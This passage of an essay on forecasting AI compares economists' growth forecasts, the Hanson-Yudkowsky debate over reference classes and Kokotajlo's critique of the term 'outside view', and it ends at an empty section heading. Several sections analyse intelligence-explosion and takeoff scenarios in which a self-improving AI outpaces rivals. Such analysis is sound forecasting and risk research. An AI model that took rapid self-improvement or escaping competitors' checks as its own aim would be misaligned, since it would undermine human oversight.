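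In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast of the following five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but add that Kokotajlo conceded, in a podcast discussion with one of them, that his predictions about its social effects had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. This record fits their view that the effects of AI are harder to foresee than its capabilities. The accuracy of his technical predictions is also a reason to listen to Kokotajlo about capabilities, on which his reply mainly depends.

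### A survey of economists and AI experts

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the published range at 0.1 to 30 percent of added growth a year over the next decade. The highest numbers tend to come from people close to the AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

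In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) studied what explains such differences. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the AI experts, 27 came from industry and 25 work on AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first giving their actual expectations and then assuming that AI had reached one of three levels by 2030.

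| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews like a capable PhD student; do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an expert five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
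| Rapid | Surpass humans at most mental and physical tasks; cut years of research to months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Growth here means average annual growth over the five years up to the date. The scenarios covered only what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a human. The researchers told respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work might delay its use.

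The next table gives each group's median growth forecasts, both unconditional, meaning what respondents actually expect, and conditional on rapid progress.

| Group | 2030, unconditional | 2030, if rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
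| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists give a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet they expect economic growth of 2.5 percent, against 2.4 percent over the previous five years. This comparison somewhat understates the effect they expect from AI, because most official and private forecasts for the same period are around 2 percent. The two long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues found for the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

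In their written reasons, economists most often explained the modest numbers by slow and uneven adoption. They cited the decades that passed before electrification, cars and personal computers raised productivity. In line with this reasoning, they estimated that generative AI would assist with 10 percent of work hours by 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. Even if AI could outdo people at most tasks by then, they expected it to assist with only 24 percent of hours.

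Some also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a number of them doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. This last argument relies on a base rate. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote more about what AI would do, such as making scientific breakthroughs that outweigh every drag on growth.

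The median economist thinks rapid AI progress would bring large changes by 2050, but all of them have some precedent. Growth would be 3.5 percent, below the 4.1 percent average of 1951 to 1973. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent, with about ten million of the lost jobs due to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of the wealth, a share they last held in 1939. No group's median forecast is close to the 30 percent growth that some models of explosive growth allow.

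One reason to be careful with these numbers is that only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey. Just two of the 69 economists were from the especially well-known group, such as Nobel laureates, though the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region. The survey also displayed past figures prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to them. If so, some of the economists' caution came from how the researchers presented the questions rather than from their own views about precedent.

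### What the economists disagree about

Cunningham (2025) compared many published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ about growth mainly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of forecasts among its sources. They applied it to the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030.

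1. Each economist gave a low, a middle and a high figure for growth, once unconditionally and once assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of figures.
2. They worked out what each economist must expect if progress is not rapid. For example, someone who expects 2.5 percent overall, and 3.3 percent in a rapid scenario with a 14 percent chance, must expect (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86, or about 2.4 percent, otherwise. This step merges the slow and moderate scenarios. The researchers dropped economists whose figures could not be made consistent, between 11 and 21 percent of them depending on the question.
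3. They pooled the curves into one distribution. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.49 percentage points, and its variance is the square of that, about 2.2.
4. They split the variance by scenario, using the rule that total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages. The part between scenarios is 5.1 percent of the total.
5. They split each part again, separating the uncertainty of individual economists from disagreement between economists.

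| Share of total variance | Individual economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the 5.1 percent comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen, so it isn't the share of disagreement that concerns AI's capabilities. The right-hand column shows the disagreement between economists, which adds up to 16.4 percent of the variance. About 98 percent of that disagreement is about what the economy would do at a given level of AI, and about 2 percent is about which level AI will reach. In terms of growth, the typical difference is about 0.6 percentage points for the economy and less than 0.1 for capabilities.

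The capability share is so small partly because these economists think rapid AI progress would not change growth very much. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter give it 20 percent or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so moving from 6.7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by 0.13 points. If they all believed rapid progress would add 20 points, the same difference in probability would raise expected growth by 2.7 points, and capabilities would matter a great deal.

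This helps reconcile the study with Cunningham's view. He was comparing published forecasts, including those of AI insiders who expect double-digit growth, and the survey included few such people. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs about rapid progress. They also note that two people who assume the rapid scenario may picture different AI systems, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about the economy. They think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

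Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect. Economists disagree much more about how likely the slow scenario is than about the rapid one, and the middle half of them give it a probability between 17 and 60 percent. The calculation counts that as disagreement within a scenario. But their median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so a rough correction would shift one or two percent of the total variance and would not change the main result.

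Other figures from the study count against Cunningham's explanation. The gap between economists' and AI experts' median forecasts for 2050 grows from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points when both groups assume the same rapid progress, whereas his explanation implies that it should shrink. The researchers also compared their results with those of a separate expert panel surveyed in February 2026, whose members thought rapid progress more likely but made similar economic forecasts.

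Differences between the groups explain fairly little of the variation in growth forecasts. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, the four groups' median forecasts range from 3.3 to 3.7 percent, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts alone range from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. The usual view that economists are cautious and AI experts are excited is therefore misleading for the near term, though it fits the 2050 forecasts somewhat better.

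### What the survey can say about method

Judging by their written reasons, the economists could easily have differed in method. People who agreed about AI's progress still disagreed about how fast firms would adopt it, how many new jobs would replace the old ones and how governments would respond. One economist might judge adoption from the history of electric motors, and another from how easily a company can install software. Or they might use the same history and disagree about whether AI faces the same obstacles. Karger and colleagues didn't assign anyone a method, so their decomposition can't separate differences over reference classes from differences over economic causes, and the 16.1 percent includes both.

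The study also has little bearing on existential catastrophe. The researchers asked about growth, work and wealth, not extinction, although a few economists mentioned existential risk as something that could reduce GDP. A small chance of extinction also has almost no effect on a median forecast, so an economist could give humanity a 5 percent chance of dying out by 2050 and still give a median growth forecast of 2.5 percent.

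## Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that AI has no matching reference class

Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, and many economists compare it with electricity. Yudkowsky thinks neither comparison can support a forecast, because an AI that improves itself would work too differently from anything in the historical record. He objects when people cite the planning-fallacy experiments to support loose comparisons that no experiment has tested. For AI, he prefers to reason about causes, though he thinks this can give only rough predictions.

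Yudkowsky was already arguing this with Hanson three years before the foom debate. In a mailing list message titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that an outside view needs past cases that are close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning repeated draws from one unchanging source. He saw no such cases for AI. Hanson had suggested, as a possible class, events that someone predicted while saying that nothing like them had ever happened. Forecasters could count how many of those events came about and how long they took. Yudkowsky asked why they shouldn't instead count predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He argued that people who choose a class after forming the question tend to choose one that gives the answer they already had in mind.

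Hanson (2005) correctly replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) set no such condition and had warned that people treat decisions as unique even when they have the information for an outside view. He also cited simple linear models, which often predict better than experts, and concluded that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. But researchers established that the linear models work by checking them against many known outcomes, which nobody could do for forecasts of advanced AI.

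### The same-barrel test

In June 2008, the day after Hanson posted his outside view of the singularity, Yudkowsky (2008) answered with a parody, *The Outside View's Domain*. Plato's *Phaedo* contains an argument that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, so life must come from death, and the souls of the dead must exist in Hades. In the parody, Plato defends this argument as an outside view. An invented critic, Phaecrinon, objects that death and sleep are different. Plato replies that managers of late software projects also say their projects are different. Phaecrinon then asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and does not relight itself the next day.

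He also brings up engineers, who landed a spacecraft on the Moon without any earlier landings to count, by calculating from the behaviour of the parts. Plato answers that we trust engineers because their calculations have often succeeded. This is a good answer, and it is awkward for Yudkowsky, because nobody has a record of successfully calculating what a self-improving AI will do. Phaecrinon admits that predictions about poorly understood things are far less certain than forecasts of Christmas shopping, and that sometimes neither view will help.

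Yudkowsky turned the objection into a test in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. The outside view works when the new case resembles past cases as closely as they resemble one another, and similar forces are at work in all of them. To apply the test, he asks what a forecaster knows and how they know it.

Yudkowsky imagines a student who planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. A forecaster who knows how this student behaves, and has similar records for hundreds of other assignments, should expect it about one day early. The forecaster can ignore the student's explanation of why this time will be different, because experiments have found that picturing the details makes people more optimistic.

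Hanson extrapolates the next growth mode from a handful of doubling times. Yudkowsky finds this interesting but thinks the cases are too far apart. He objects more to Hanson's advice to distrust any further argument about how self-improving AI would work. Nobody has a set of earlier transitions in which forecasters who extrapolated growth rates did better than those who reasoned about causes, and the only evidence for ignoring the details comes from studies of students and shoppers.

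Hanson replied that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the argument, since he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's case than most people had. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end arguments, but said that the 2008 post had done so by suggesting that people take the inside view to show off. Another commenter observed that predicting someone's evidence will be weak is different from refusing to hear it. Hanson's position in this exchange is the stronger one, given how long he went on debating the details, but his willingness to listen doesn't supply the missing evidence about earlier transitions.

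The test also has a weakness that Yudkowsky's own Plato points out. Any software manager can claim that a project comes from a new barrel, and Phaecrinon can only answer that such managers are fools. To decide whether AI belongs with farming and industry, a forecaster needs some idea of how all three work. Yudkowsky listed several differences, including an AI's ability to rewrite its own code and to think at the speed of transistors. Hanson answered that people have always improved their means of improvement, and that AI would continue this pattern. By then their argument was about AI and economic growth, and counting past cases could not have settled it.

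A comparison that fails the same-barrel test can still be useful. Hanson agreed that comparisons get harder as things differ more, but he saw no sharp point at which they become useless. Plato makes the same point using a cat. If you have only ever seen people sleep, their eight hours may be your best guess for how long a cat sleeps. The guess would be too low, but much better than ten minutes or a month. The same-barrel test is therefore a good reason to give the growth record less weight, but not to ignore it.

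### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky uses the name "reference class tennis" for a dispute in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. He illustrates it with three classes that people might use for self-improving AI.

The blogger taw put belief in a coming singularity in the class of beliefs in a new world, good or evil. Taw said such beliefs had come true 0 percent of the time and concluded that people should dismiss this one too. Hanson's class is past growth transitions, such as farming and industry. If Yudkowsky had to choose a class, he would use enormous changes in how the world produces complex designs. He counts two, the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. From these he would conclude that anyone who expects things to continue much as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

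*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a post in which Yudkowsky explains why he ranks the origin of life so high. Before life began, a star that burned unusually long had no effect on what the next star would be like. The first molecule that copied itself also made errors, and some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so improvements could build on earlier ones. Human designers brought another change of this size. By his figures, a mutation that gives a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day.

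Yudkowsky writes that once people know how AI turned out, the matching reference class will look obvious to them. If one AI races ahead, they will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like the adoption of farming. If nothing happens, they will compare the excitement to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

Taw's class is the weakest of the three because it groups beliefs by what people hoped or feared and ignores their reasons, so a prophet reading scripture and an engineer studying computers go into the same class. Any prophecies of human extinction in taw's record must also have failed, since otherwise nobody would be alive to keep the record. Taw had used the same method against cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, by comparing it with other promises of eternal life. In *Meta question here*, a commenter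 compared it instead with technologies that people thought could prolong a patient's life or preserve things, and got roughly the opposite result. The commenter added that every developing technology has some peculiar feature, so taw's method would give almost any of them a near-zero chance of success. Taw's record is a fair reason to be wary of enthusiasts, but it contains little information about machines.

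Hanson's reference class at least consists of changes in growth, which is what he wants to forecast. Yudkowsky's has two members, billions of years apart, and badly fails his own test. He doesn't dispute this. He uses the origin of life only to show how large a change might be, and says he would rather not reason by analogy at all.

He also thinks disputes about causes are easier to settle, because people can break a causal claim into pieces and check them. When people start from different reference classes, he doesn't know what they can do next. This is only partly convincing. The 2008 dialogue ends with Plato replying that two people who argue about causes may agree on something foolish, and that either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable. Phaecrinon gives no answer before the dialogue ends. Hanson and Yudkowsky then argued about causes for weeks that autumn without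 reaching agreement.

### Causal reasoning and weak predictions

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky divides forecasting problems by how well people understand the causes. If they understand every part precisely, as with a moon rocket or a computer chip, they can use what he calls the strong inside view to calculate a result that nobody has seen before. If the causes are messy but the same kind of task has come up many times, he recommends the outside view. For something new that they understand only in part, he recommends the weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and drawing loose conclusions only where the support clearly favors one side.

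His example is Moore's Law, the trend for computing power to double roughly every 18 months. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had extended the trend on a chart far past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that human engineers had produced the trend, while much faster minds would be doing the engineering in the later years of Kurzweil's chart. He did not object to someone in 2008 extending the trend to 2015, because the engineers would still be human.

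In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky connects this with a criticism the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. The Phillips curve, a statistical relation between inflation and unemployment, came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and employers changed their expectations, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists should model the causes of such curves. Yudkowsky says that people predicting the effects of AI should likewise model the causes of growth curves.

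Yudkowsky makes only qualitative predictions this way. He imagines engineers who think a million times faster than humans, and so get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. He is confident that they would improve technology faster than we do, and says he would be "downright indignant" if they didn't. But he won't say how much faster, or whether progress would follow an exponential curve. When Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates, Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that the theory should produce numbers.

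### A model of reinvested cognitive effort

In the 2013 paper, he tries to state the theory more exactly. The main question is how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, where the important number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. For AI, k is roughly how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible.

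If k is 0.8, the first unit leads to 0.8 more, then 0.64, and so on, and the total never exceeds 5 units. If k is 1.1, the gains keep growing, and after 50 rounds the gain per round is 117 times the first. The length of a round matters just as much. The reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on a few neutrons that appeared after a delay. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Rounds are long for an AI that has to wait for a new chip factory, but may be very short for one that can rewrite its own code.

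Yudkowsky sets out three possibilities. With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually across the economy, which he takes to be roughly Hanson's view. With k far above 1 and short rounds, the result is foom.

Moore's Law gives a simple example. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then the researchers start running on those computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this literally, since physical limits would stop it. When he asked Kurzweil about it, Kurzweil suggested that the work might get harder as fast as the researchers got better. We can include that in the sum by assuming each doubling takes some multiple of the work of the one before.

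| Work for each doubling, relative to the one before | Months for the first four doublings | Total for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 36 months |
| 1.5 times | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 72 months |
| 2 times | 18, 18, 18, 18 | No limit |
| 2.5 times | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | No limit |

So the forecast changes completely when the multiple passes 2. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's spending on developing each generation of chips has grown exponentially, but that computing power has doubled faster than the spending. That would put the multiple between 1 and 2, on the explosive side. However, the calculation treats faster thinking as a substitute for everything Intel bought, including factories and experiments. If each doubling also requires a factory that takes six months to build, faster thinking can't bring the doubling time below six months.

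Yudkowsky therefore puts more weight on better software, which an AI could run on computers it already has or can rent. One piece of evidence is that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power. Human programmers made those improvements, so they show that better programs were possible but not that an AI could have found them. Other evidence from chess points the other way, because a fixed program needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating.

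Yudkowsky relies most on human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and our brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve as it increased. This is evidence against the idea that every step must be far harder than the last. But the evidence comes from a single lineage, and he grants that selection for intelligence probably strengthened over time and that the difficulty of improving intelligence is almost certainly different for engineers.

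Researchers still disagree about the returns. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's work as early theory and cites critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet, who expect diminishing returns or other basic limits to prevent a rapid takeoff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. This evidence supports Yudkowsky's focus on software, but it doesn't show how likely an explosion is.

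### The argument over abstractions

Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky were using different abstractions, meaning different choices of which details to ignore. He didn't accept that he was relying on surface resemblances while Yudkowsky reasoned about causes. His example in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* is a hammer. You need its length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. Neither set of features is deeper, and the right one depends on the purpose. He thought the right abstractions for the creation of machine minds came from studies of innovation and economic growth.

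In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky answers that people need a causal picture to choose the features. Hanson had said that the burden of carrying a hammer in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass. But a thin ten-foot pin has little of either and would be terrible to pack. You notice that shape matters when you imagine putting the pin in the toolkit. Yudkowsky likewise thought that Hanson had nearly assumed his conclusion by calling brains, farming, industry and AI all "singularities".

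Yudkowsky is right that choosing a reference class depends on ideas about causes, and Hanson's reply mostly concedes this. Hanson said that his list of transitions wasn't arbitrary, because it came from theories of growth that thousands of researchers had tested over decades. His position therefore also rests on causal theory, with the advantage of a longer record. This fits his later remark that the inside and outside views form a continuum.

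Hanson wanted new concepts to be tested on familiar cases first. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson calls the distant future "just the wrong place to try new things". He tested the idea of rapid self-improvement on the case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without having become radically productive. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

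Yudkowsky called this comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting". Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not its members' brains, and he expects an AI to improve its own intelligence. Engelbart's failure is a useful warning about how little a small group can do with a few brilliant ideas, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that can redesign itself, which nobody had in 1968.

The choice of abstraction also affects which factors a model includes. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's model of an economy full of copied human minds left out the largest effects, which would come from faster, bigger and especially better-designed minds. He emphasized design because no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it is small. That is fair, but all the omitted factors would make growth faster, so Yudkowsky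 had good reason to think the model's estimate was too low.

Hanson's theories have passed many more tests than Yudkowsky's, but in economies where humans did all the research. They could fail once that changes, just as the Phillips curve failed when economic conditions changed. Yudkowsky's concepts are meant for the new conditions but have passed hardly any tests.

### Confidence without a track record

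In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky wondered how weak causal arguments had done in the past when they conflicted with extrapolated trends, and he had trouble thinking of a single case. He later brought up one, the Phillips curve, but one case is too few to establish a track record. Hanson was sceptical of the weak inside view and said he would defer to a systematic record of which style of argument had been right.

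The available record on AI is discouraging, although it covers a different kind of prediction. For the 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, researchers at Yudkowsky's own institute collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Experts disagreed widely with one another, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Yudkowsky could reply that he had always said nobody could predict the date, but knowing how AI worked had not helped people forecast it.

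A causal model can deserve confidence before anyone has tested it as a whole, if its parts have a good record. A commenter on *in defense of the outside view* goes further and says that all views are outside views, because all knowledge of the future comes from known regularities. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, used the known behavior of neutrons and uranium atoms to calculate that it would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. Yudkowsky grants that nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood neutrons and uranium, and that complicated models leave plenty of room for error when there is little data to fit them to.

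His reasoning therefore deserves less confidence the more untested steps a prediction needs. Faster researchers would very probably make faster progress, a prediction that needs hardly any such steps, but Hanson could accept it too. For one AI to leave everyone else behind, its returns must stay high for a long time, it must not need much from the outside world, and others must fail to catch up. Yudkowsky has less support for these claims. In the 2013 paper he wouldn't say whether an AI's climb to superintelligence would take years or seconds, and if it took years, competitors would have time to copy it.

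Even so, weak support can be enough for a modest probability. If each of those three steps has a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent, which is consistent with the figure of over 10 percent that Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky in 2008. If each step has a 20 percent chance, the result is 0.8 percent, which fits Hanson's own estimate of less than 1 percent. Choosing between 50 and 20 percent for each step requires evidence about how AI systems improve and how quickly rivals can copy them.

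## Daniel Kokotajlo's case for dropping the term "outside view"

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI is similar enough to past cases to base a forecast on them. Kokotajlo noticed that much of what people called the outside view didn't involve past cases. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, posted in June 2021, he asked people to stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and to name the method they were using. On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, to "taboo" a word means to avoid it so you have to spell out what you mean.

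### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had summarized *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book about his forecasting tournaments, and the research behind it. He was excited by the outside view and wrote that people should use it far more than they naturally would. He still liked reference classes in 2021, but he turned against the term "outside view" after noticing how many different things people, himself included, were using it to describe.

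Kokotajlo's essay opens with someone telling him that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, so any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a takeoff is its rise to far greater abilities.) Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if we had seen many takeoffs. A reader defended the remark, arguing that without examples we lack good causal models even more than we lack similar cases. Kokotajlo replied with the Moon landing, which Yudkowsky had also used as an example of success without similar past cases. But the lack of a good reference class for AI doesn't make anyone's causal model of it reliable, and both methods may be weak.

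### What people called the outside view

Kokotajlo listed the practices from memory, after hundreds of conversations with dozens of people. Reference class forecasting, the original meaning, comes first.

Trend extrapolation is fairly close to reference-class forecasting, but it uses past data from one continuing series instead of many finished cases. For example, someone might reason that AGI would make the world economy grow enormously, and then estimate when AGI will arrive by extending the record of economic growth. "Foxy aggregation" means trying several methods and averaging their answers, using intuition to set the weights. The name comes from Tetlock's "foxes", forecasters who draw on many ideas, in contrast to "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory.

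In bias correction, people adjust a forecast to account for a bias in themselves or those around them. For example, people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a community that worries about AI, so a member might move their own estimate to a later date. In deference, people adopt the view of a large group, such as the experts in a survey or the traders in a market.

The remaining practices may involve no data. Some people distrust a claim because it is weird and sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult. Others appeal to a prior, the probability they start from before looking at the particular evidence. A prior can come from a reference class, but Kokotajlo had heard people attribute priors to the outside view when they came from raw intuition.

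Kokotajlo's impression, not based on a count, was that only about 20 percent of uses of the term involved reference classes. But one reader of the essay had rarely met the problem, because people who mentioned an outside view usually made clear which trend or experts they meant.

### What people called the inside view

The list for "inside view" is just as mixed. It includes detailed models of how something works, such as an argument that language data contains enough structure for a large enough system to learn general intelligence from it. It also includes having any model at all, expertise in a relevant subject, and intuitions from imagining a scenario in detail. Deference and trend extrapolation are on this list too, but here the deference is to a few trusted people, and the forecaster also argues that the trend is the right one to extend. Ajeya Cotra's model of when AI might transform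 the world is on both lists.

These overlaps make the labels hard to use. Someone who extends a trend without comment takes the outside view, but if they explain why they chose that trend, they switch to the inside view. So a forecaster who believes the outside view is more respectable has a reason not to explain the choice.

Kokotajlo grants that some pattern connects the items on each list. For instance, intuition may be a kind of unconscious matching with past cases. But he thinks he could shuffle all the items into new pairs of lists that would be at least as principled.

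### Credit that other methods haven't earned

Kokotajlo mainly objects that people "illicitly" transfer the good reputation of reference class forecasting to other practices called "outside view". That reputation rests on studies of student assignments and building projects, which provide no evidence about whether claims that sound like science fiction tend to be false.

The transfer is harder to spot with bias correction. A planner who adds 32 percent to a road's budget to correct for optimism takes that figure from finished roads. Suppose someone expects AGI in 20 years, worries about having spent too much time with enthusiasts, and doubles the figure to 40. This person used intuition to choose both the bias and the size of the correction, and may not have considered biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo accepts that such a correction may be valid, but he objects to calling it the outside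 view because the original lesson was to correct biases by using reference classes.

Among the other practices, averaging has some evidence behind it, because the best political forecasters in Tetlock's early research tended to combine several approaches. That evidence supports only averaging, so it doesn't justify dismissing AI risk because it sounds weird. Kokotajlo thinks every practice on both lists, even distrust of the weird, is right for some situations.

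### One sentence with eight meanings

The sentence "on the outside view, AI doom is unlikely" could have any of the meanings in the table below. One is analogy, which Kokotajlo describes as a reference class held to lower standards, meaning that there may be only a few cases and they may resemble the new one only loosely.

| Method | What the speaker might mean | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
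| Reference class | "Few of the past technologies in this class caused a catastrophe." | A full list of cases, and a rule for including them that doesn't depend on how they turned out |
| Analogy | "AI is like nuclear power, and we survived that." | Reasons to think the two are alike in whatever makes a catastrophe likely or unlikely |
| Trend extrapolation | "Technology has been getting safer for decades, and it will go on doing so." | A measured series, and a reason to expect its causes to last once AI is very capable |
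| Averaging of methods | "I tried five methods, and the average was low." | The five results, the weights, and some sign that the methods don't share the same mistake |
| Bias correction | "I would have said 20 percent, but my friends all worry about AI, so I say 5." | An estimate of how large the bias is, and a check for biases the other way |
| Deference | "Most experts think it is unlikely." | Who the experts are, how they were chosen, and how well they have done on similar questions |
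| Distrust of weird claims | "It sounds like science fiction." | How often equally strange claims from equally informed people have come true |
| Intuitive prior | "It feels like the sort of thing that hardly ever happens." | The speaker's record with similar intuitions |

A critic would have to answer each version differently. A better list of past technologies is relevant to the first version but not to the one based on deferring to experts. The versions can also conflict, since experts might worry about something that has no precedent.

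The ambiguity also makes it harder to tell how much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from differences in method. Two people who both claim to take the outside view may be using unrelated methods, while two who seem to be on opposite sides may both be extending trends and disagree only about which trend to extend. Sorting people by label could therefore easily lead to overestimating or underestimating the role of method.

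### Replies to the essay

The essay received several reviews when LessWrong users looked back at the best posts of 2021. The most critical, by Alex Altair, praised the writing but rejected the main point and called the advice far too absolute. Altair considers many of the listed uses valid and argues that concepts such as "truth" and "entropy" are worth having even though people misuse those words too. Altair also thinks Kokotajlo misunderstood the purpose of a taboo. In Altair's view, people set a word aside for a while to remember why they formed the concept and to see whether breaking it down helps, and then they may use the word again.

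Altair remembered people using "taboo the outside view" as a slogan in conversations, usually with bad results. But another reviewer reported that when someone cited the essay in person, it "immediately improved the discussion". Neither gave details of a conversation, so we can't tell which effect is more common. Kokotajlo asked Altair for examples and suggested polling the community. Altair's milder advice was to pause and consider saying something more specific. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his own version.

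Another reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth model "the outside view" had made it sound stronger than it was, but kept using both terms. For this reviewer, taking an outside view means looking for patterns, and taking an inside view means looking for mechanisms. The reviewer considers neither better in general, and neither term very precise about what an argument relies on. This usage answers much of Kokotajlo's complaint, because calling an argument an outside view no longer makes it seem more credible. But it works only if listeners understand the term the same way, and many have read that the outside view beats the inside view.

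One reader defended even distrust of weird claims as a kind of reference class. If a stranger hands you a flyer claiming that the government is hoarding entangled particles that can treat cancer, you can dismiss it without knowing any physics, because nearly all strange claims on random flyers are false. The argument is good for flyers, but to apply it to AI you would need to know how often strange warnings from researchers in the field have been false, and that rate could be quite different. The defence turns a vague distrust into a class that people can examine, which is what Kokotajlo wanted.

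The same reader gave a more useful example from AI. Some people argued that AI had reached insect-level intelligence just as computers reached the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared machines with insects in about 1990, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that computers had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s. If capable people keep getting this impression decades apart, it is weak evidence. Another reader objected that Bostrom's remark was probably a quip, and the first agreed that the old cases matter less when someone makes the new comparison carefully.

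Yudkowsky doubted that a ban would help. He predicted that people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting" and claim the same authority for it. Kokotajlo added analogy to his list in response, but thought the change of words still worthwhile because "reference class" prompts a listener to ask which class and why that one. He also found the rule hard to apply. That August he suggested "real reason" to another researcher who had used "inside view" for the main reason behind a proposal. The researcher didn't think the two terms meant the same thing, and Kokotajlo said he regretted bringing it up.

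### Combining several methods

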